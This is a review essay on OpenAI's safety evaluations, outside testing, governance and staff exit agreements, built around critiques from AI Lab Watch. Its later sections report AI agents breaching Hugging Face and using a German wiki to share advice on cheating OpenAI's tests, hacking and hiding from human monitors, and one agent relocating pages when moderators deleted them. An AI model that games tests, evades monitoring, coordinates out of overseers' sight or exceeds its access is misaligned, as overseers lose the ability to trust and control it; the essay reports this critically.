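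The post also did not mention that OpenAI had added a monitor to block dangerous biological answers, which reduced the practical danger. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours producing 309 unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor missed four of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

### The hacking tests

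OpenAI tested o3's cybersecurity capabilities with more than a hundred "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With twelve attempts at each and no internet access, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. OpenAI wrote that this was not enough for a High rating, but did not say what success rate would be.

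Stein-Perlman cited a higher score, 70%, from OpenAI's Deep Research agent and wrote that it was achieved without the internet. In its text, OpenAI gives 70% for the released version with internet access and 47% without it. The post's figure may come from a version without safeguards that OpenAI adjusted to do better offline. Internet access matters because the agent had sometimes looked up published solutions. Its single-attempt success rate on professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7% once OpenAI removed the attempts in which it had found hints or answers online.

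OpenAI wrote that even the inflated 70% fell short of its High threshold. This implies that the threshold was either above 70% or not a simple percentage, but readers cannot tell which.

OpenAI's conclusion about hacking was better supported than its conclusion about biology. Part of the evidence came from a new test called Cyber Range, which Stein-Perlman mentioned but did not rebut. The model had to attack a simulated network, in one case based on a small online retailer, by finding weaknesses and combining them in the right order. No model succeeded alone or with a rough plan, and models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the attack code. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, also tested o3. It solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

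### Weak elicitation

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model. AI Lab Watch argued that companies often don't, because they withhold useful tools or mark correct answers wrong for bad formatting. Users can fix these problems. In the most extreme example, which concerned Meta, outside researchers repeated a set of hacking tests with better methods and raised the score from 5% to 100%.

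Stein-Perlman called the examples "cherry-picked" because companies publish too little for a systematic study. Only one was about OpenAI. On tasks that resemble AI research, OpenAI gave its models one attempt, although a real user can often try several times and keep the best result. Extra attempts can raise a score considerably. Deep Research, for example, solved about 30% of the professional hacking challenges with one attempt and 70% with twelve.

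OpenAI said it counted single attempts on one of its programming tests because a working engineer does not have the hidden tests that determine whether a solution is correct, so the model should not benefit from them either. This is a fair point for tasks where a good answer is hard to recognise, but it is weaker where the user can run the program and see whether it works.

OpenAI's report contains a sign of weak elicitation that the post did not mention. One test was built from code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI suspected that the older model o3-mini scored badly on it partly because the model had trouble with the format for calling tools. OpenAI did not estimate how much higher its models might have scored with better elicitation.

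### Replies from readers

In the forum discussion of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a reader called the argument somewhat circular and asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman's main request was for OpenAI to state its own standard, so the objection is less serious than it would be if the request had been to adopt someone else's.

Another reader defended very high thresholds, arguing that a model can do well on current tests and still be of little use in real life, because the tests don't require long-term memory or continued learning. If that is right, o3's high scores are poor evidence of danger, but they can't be evidence of safety either, so OpenAI would need some other basis for its conclusion.

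Under the heading "So what?", Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions in practice, and that he could not really see how they would help governments. He said he was writing about them anyway because companies relied on them, interpreted them badly and were not improving. He had also started a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he described in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* as more or less the only analysis of its kind.

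In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Stein-Perlman noted in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, yet OpenAI had reached a different conclusion about o3 in April. OpenAI did not rely on the scores alone, since it had also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on the new model. But the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3's published results had ruled out danger. It also shows that OpenAI's assessments could affect its safeguards, contrary to what Stein-Perlman expected.

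By August, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that OpenAI and three rivals all said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

### What other reviewers found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) independently checked the central complaint by comparing reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test. None of the three companies stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, gave full details of its elicitation, or provided an example question.

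OpenAI did comparatively well. Its account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, though its account of the long-form questions met only 8 of 22. DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so it could meet the main request by publishing numbers it already has.

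They also found a case where the choice of test hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on its version of the virology test, where the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published this harder method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have used it.

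About half of OpenAI's biological evaluations were question-and-answer tests of this sort, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* by Epoch AI, a research group. It found that models quickly reach top scores on these tests and that the implications for real-world risk are uncertain.

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment for its broad tests and varied outside testers. The lead was narrow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all received a C+. The reviewers also found gaps that Stein-Perlman would have recognised. No company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its own evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, reporting that the tests finished only after a period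 of broad use inside the company.

### OpenAI's account of its outside testing

By then the entry "Currently nothing" was long out of date. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's reasoning, which is the deeper access Stein-Perlman had asked for in 2024. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI had outsiders review its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do with them, and changed the method in response.

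Publication is more restricted, because OpenAI reviews and approves what testers publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. One contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication, while another lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers regardless of the results, and some decline payment. Several testers have published detailed reports under these terms, and SecureBio has released biological test results for an unreleased OpenAI model alongside scores from human experts. But readers cannot know whether OpenAI has ever withheld approval.

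After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill to keep their access.

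### The wiki incident and California's law

The investigation did not reveal another incident that OpenAI employees reportedly knew about. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming site, as a message board. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup.

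OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. The company had also declined to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face breach.

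OpenAI's defence was that it had already disclosed similar misalignment and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards", with a framework to follow in the coming weeks. The defence has some merit, since TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that agents posting on a dormant wiki do not fit neatly into the European Union's categories of serious incident. But OpenAI could have told the public what it knew without an industry standard. It did send a report to the European Commission, which would not say when it received it, but such reports go to regulators, not the public.

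California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of what Stein-Perlman wanted. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set their danger thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law does not require a company to name the test score that would have changed its conclusion.

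Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as such an incident only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the wiki and Hugging Face incidents.

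## Staff departures, exit agreements and control of the company

Transparency laws cover only part of what happens inside an AI company, and the public often learns the rest from current and former employees. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI resigned. Within days, reporters found that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it. Stein-Perlman followed both stories in forum posts, but said very little about the board and nonprofit that were supposed to keep OpenAI's leaders in check.

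### The resignations of May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the Superalignment team. Sutskever also sat on the board, and in November 2023 he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never went back to work, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs.

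Leike explained his decision publicly. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and thought the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for its next generations of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that at OpenAI, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

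Stein-Perlman collected the news in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a post he updated over several days while "not paying much attention". He first wrote that the reasons for the resignations were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI", but they became much clearer after Leike's posts. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a response, which Stein-Perlman said "doesn't really say anything".

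That was a little harsh. Altman and Brockman did take a position, which Kahn summarises as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future models safe. Leike had wanted more preparation for future models, so he and the two executives disagreed about how to do safety research. But they did not answer his complaint about computing power, which was the part that outsiders could compare with a public promise.

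Readers of Stein-Perlman's post argued about what the resignations showed. One thought the Superalignment team had been for show from the beginning. Another replied that a company interested only in its image would have spent the money on advertising and lobbying, since the typical politician had never heard of the team. This second reader thought OpenAI contained rival factions, and the one that cared most about safety had lost. The first answered that if the winners could drive the others out, the company's values were in effect the winners' values. The two readers disagreed about whether OpenAI was sincere in 2023, but their accounts imply much the same behaviour afterwards.

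### The promise of 20%

When it announced the team, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Stein-Perlman had called the pledge small before anyone resigned.

A fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as that total grows. In an example with invented numbers, OpenAI has secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing power a year, and its total doubles every year. The team gets 20 units every year on a generous reading of the pledge, and 20 units altogether, or 5 a year, on a strict one.

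| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI would have 1,500 units over the four years. The team would receive 80 of them (about 5%) on the generous reading and 20 (about 1.3%) on the strict one. Either way, OpenAI could say it had kept its 20% promise.

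One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Nobody told the team which reading was right. Whatever the promise meant, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never kept it. The team got a far smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

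Others have since given similar accounts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, said OpenAI broke the commitment, which had been a key part of recruiting many people. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by gentic.news, cites sources who put the real share at 1% to 2%.

The Superalignment team may have had more computing power than its colleagues thought fair, as Hendrycks had heard. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access got worse after the fight over Altman's firing in November 2023, when it lost Sutskever's influence, but another said access had been bad from the start.

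A share of 1% or 2% in the first year would not have broken OpenAI's promise if most of the computing power was due in the fourth. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and a pledge with that schedule would have guaranteed the team almost nothing when it was recruiting. Stein-Perlman had criticised the size of the promise on the assumption that OpenAI would keep it, and Kahn's evidence suggests that this assumption was too generous.

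### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had an "extremely restrictive" agreement for departing employees. It forbade them from ever criticising the company, or from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. In many cases this stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

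Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and said the company had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

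Stein-Perlman thought Altman should have focused on whether OpenAI had threatened to take people's equity, not whether it had done so, because the threat bore on the company's honesty and could keep people quiet even if no one carried it out. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that OpenAI's equity consists of special units rather than ordinary shares, so the company could let former staff keep their units but forbid them to sell. The claim that equity was "never clawed back" might then be true but of little comfort to former staff.

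Stein-Perlman also found Altman's ignorance surprising, since some outsiders seemed to have known about the agreements for a while. He considered the charitable explanation that Altman was speaking narrowly about vested equity and that his statement was technically true. Vox then published leaked company documents, including papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Stein-Perlman allowed that Altman might not read everything he signed, but thought this document seemed quite important. He concluded that the documents were in tension with Altman's statement, but did not call it a lie. The signature proves that Altman approved the powers, but not that he knew how staff were using them when people left.

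A forum reader had argued that most technology companies cannot take back vested shares, so OpenAI must have been withholding something employees had not yet earned. After reading about the leaked documents, the reader conceded that OpenAI had credibly threatened to take vested equity and was an outlier in being able to do so.

On 23 May, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees, except where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. Stein-Perlman called the release great news, but wondered whether the words "standard exit agreement" in OpenAI's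 first statement to Vox might exclude many people.

### Who was free to speak?

It was hard to check, because a person still bound by the agreement could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on a forum about a week later, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Its list of possible signatories included people working on AI safety for the American and British governments. The post asked former employees who had been released to say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative.

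The replies gave innocent reasons for silence, although five out of 500 looks damning. One former employee had received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but still seemed to forbid mentioning the agreement, so this person had to write back for permission before telling anyone. Some emails released people from particular clauses, while in others OpenAI stated only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had signed and was unsure of her email's legal status because the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

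Barnes also doubted that the clause was the main reason people kept quiet. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had never thought that OpenAI could take back her equity. In her experience, confidentiality agreements mattered more. A former employee who criticises a company based on something they saw at work already breaks confidentiality, so the ban on disparagement further restricts only criticism based on public information. She also pointed to the informal power that AI companies have over researchers who want to work with them. If she is right, the release of May 2024 ended an indefensible practice but removed only one of several reasons for silence, and perhaps not the main one.

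Anthropic faced the same questions that summer. A co-founder said the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them in severance agreements by default and was now removing them. Former staff reported that some of Anthropic's agreements had also been secret. Stein-Perlman gave the agreements their own section on AI Lab Watch. When the co-founder asked people to keep up the pressure, Stein-Perlman responded with a list of other demands, including that Anthropic publish the agreement governing the trust that helps choose its board. The financial stakes were much lower than at OpenAI, since a person who refused Anthropic's terms would typically lose some severance pay rather than years of earnings.

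In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy, which explains how staff can report wrongdoing. It was the first leading AI company to do so, according to AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was still the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its full policy, though the institute noted that OpenAI had done so only after the press reports.

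Two years later, in early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job.

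*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI referred to "a thorough investigation". OpenAI has not specified what the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fired them for a serious leak or a useful conversation. The case still fits Barnes's point, since it concerned confidentiality rather than disparagement.

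### The board and the nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and since 2019 the nonprofit has controlled a company that runs its commercial business. The nonprofit's board is accountable to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to investors. The board had the power to fire the chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it could not keep him out of the job. By May 2025 the board's members had "almost entirely changed", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

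Investors reportedly disliked the arrangement after the firing. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue goals besides profit, and to end the nonprofit board's control over it. Large sums depended on some kind of restructuring. An investment round led by SoftBank, for example, required OpenAI to complete one by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan for independence. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would keep control of it and own a large share. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have tried to block the change, agreed that October not to object. In return OpenAI made 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes. Three of them bear directly on safety:

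- When directors of the new corporation make decisions about safety and security, they must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The nonprofit has approval rights over those decisions and can halt the release of a model.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the corporation's safety practices.

Not For Private Gain (2026) later gave a stricter account of the directors' duty, under which they may consider only the mission in such decisions, not investors' financial interests. OpenAI maintained that the restructuring simplified the company and gave the nonprofit more resources while leaving it in charge.

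Stein-Perlman appears to have published no judgement of the restructuring, and AI Lab Watch stopped a month before the settlement. His clearest remark on the board is in his review of the Preparedness Framework, where he said he did not expect the board to overrule OpenAI's leaders successfully. The settlement gives the board firmer legal grounds to overrule them. But the board already had the legal power it needed in 2023, and it lost because the staff sided with Altman.

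### How the site recorded these matters

By Hendrycks's count, about 20% of the 2024 scorecard's points for internal governance were for not using non-disparagement agreements and 30% were for whistleblower policies. He was sceptical of both. He noted that California already protects whistleblowers and that the scorecard had no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He also thought it gave too much credit for being a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. Older companies such as Microsoft and Google have more procedures to restrain their leaders, and their chief executives are easier to fire than OpenAI's.

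Hendrycks wrote this before Vox's report. What had happened to OpenAI's board supports his doubts about the value of legal structure. His surprise at the points for non-disparagement agreements does not hold up well, because Stein-Perlman had identified the practice as a warning sign before most people knew that OpenAI used it.

When Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in 2025, he left out the governance category. The exit agreements and the broken promise about computing power belonged instead on a separate page of "integrity incidents", which he had added in July 2024. It listed times when companies had misled people, broken promises or behaved in shady ways. A year later, AI Lab Watch still linked to it from the front page, next to the new scores.

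In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's *New page: Integrity*, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short Google DeepMind's section was. Stein-Perlman gave DeepMind a little credit, but warned that OpenAI and Anthropic talk more in public and make more commitments, which is good but also gives them more commitments to break. He knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal affairs, because xAI never talked about safety. He had wanted to compare the companies' overall integrity but gave up because he had little confidence in judgements he could not easily justify.

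The warning matters most for the 20% pledge, because a company that had made no such pledge could not have broken it. It is a weaker excuse for the exit agreements, because OpenAI had made no unusual public promise about them. A company that never mentioned safety would deserve the same criticism for threatening its former staff.

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work since it disbanded the Superalignment team. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company had reassigned a group responsible for keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

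That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. No one seems to have lost their job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic only in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

OpenAI rejected the word "disbanded". It told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). This is close to what the Financial Times had described, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether leaders in separate areas still amount to a team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman's explanation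 that stronger technology needed stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

This is defensible, because specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems that a separate department would only write reports about. But they may also answer to people with a product to ship, and no single group is clearly responsible for raising the alarm. OpenAI made a similar case in 2024 for bringing safety and capabilities closer together, just after it disbanded Leike's team. This time at least one piece of evidence supports it. Days after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, although it has not said who made that decision.
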